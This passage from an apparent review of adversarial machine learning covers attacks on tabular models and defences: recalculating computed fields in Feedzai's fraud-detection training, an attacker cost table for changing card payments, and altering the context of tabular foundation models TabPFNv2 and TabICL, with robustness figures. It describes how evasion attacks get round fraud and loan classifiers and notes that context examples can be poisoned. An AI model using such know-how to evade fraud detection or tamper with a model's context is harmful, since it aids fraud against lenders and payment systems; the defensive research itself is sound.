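The retraining figure for the Lending Club network is lower than the 85.2% above because this comparison used more altered examples. Added rules and retraining were clearly not equally effective on the Lending Club random forest, although Simonetto and colleagues conclude that they are. On the neural network, either defence mainly slowed the attack. MoEvA2 took about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84%, compared with 12 generations on the undefended network.

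A more basic objection is that, in practice, the lender's software would calculate the extra columns, so an applicant could never get them wrong. The new rules hinder only attack software that searches for the columns' values separately. An attack that recalculated the columns after every change, as CAPGD does with the loan formula, would always satisfy the rules. The columns might still make the model harder to mislead, but the experiments don't separate that effect from the difficulty of the search. The fall from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic may therefore overstate the protection.

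### Carrying changes through to computed fields

Melo and other researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, build the recalculation into adversarial training. After the attack changes a raw detail of a card payment, such as its amount, time, location or card, the software recalculates the fields the model uses. Experts had designed about 250 of these fields for a working system.

If a payment's amount changes, the software can update the card's hourly total exactly. If its time changes, the update is harder because different payments then fall within the same hour. For totals that cover many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, the software looks up the average value at the new time. For smaller groups, a separate model estimates the total. The team dropped the fields that this model estimated poorly, which did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance.

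Fraud experts helped to set the cost of each change on a scale where making every change to the maximum costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

An attacker with a budget of 30 therefore cannot change cards. The attacker can see the model's scores but not its internal workings. In each round of training, the team attacked a sample of the fraudulent payments and updated the model on the results. The model consists of decision trees, which Kireev and colleagues' gradient-based training cannot handle.

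The test used online card payments from a data set of about 34 million, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive reduced it to the level of guessing. The models trained on attacks were much more robust but performed 4–7% worse on unaltered payments, with the largest loss after training on the most aggressive attacks.

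The model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. Budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar protection, partly because both allow the same kinds of change. The team acknowledges that the costs are illustrative. For a fraudster who already has dozens of stolen cards, switching cards might be much cheaper than the table lists.

### Defending tabular foundation models

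A defender can alter a tabular foundation model's context, the stored examples it refers to, instead of retraining the model. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*.

To improve the context, they split the examples into five parts. They attacked the records in one part while the model used the other four as its context, then put the altered records back with their correct labels. They repeated this for each part, for up to 20 rounds. Each attack started from the original records, so the changes could not build up beyond the budget.

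The table shows the share of records in the critical class, such as loans to reject, that each model still labelled correctly under CAA, which combines CAPGD with a genetic search:

| Model and defence | Lending Club | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, retrained | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, altered context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
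| TabICL, none | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, retrained | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, altered context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Altering the context worked better in every case, and overall accuracy on unaltered records fell by at most about two percentage points. Djilani and colleagues think altering the context worked better because these models depend more on their context than on their weights when adapting to a new task.

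The strength of the attack used in training mattered a great deal. When the team altered TabPFNv2's context with CAPGD alone, the model labelled 94.7% of the phishing links correctly under CAPGD. Under CAA it labelled only 25.9% correctly, almost the same as with no defence, so a defender who tested only with CAPGD would have missed this weakness.

The best specialised networks were still more robust after ordinary adversarial training, scoring 69.9% on Lending Club, 91.8% on phishing links and 66.6% on intensive care. But each of those scores comes from a different network, and the training sometimes made a network worse. On Lending Club, it lowered STG's score under attack from 52.6% to 13.4% and left TabNet unable to identify any loans in the critical class, even unaltered ones. High scores can also be misleading because the measure ignores false alarms, so a model that rejected every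 loan would score 100% with or without an attack.

Storing the defence in the context also gives an attacker something new to tamper with. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* recommends treating the context examples as security-sensitive data and checking where they came from and whether their labels are right.
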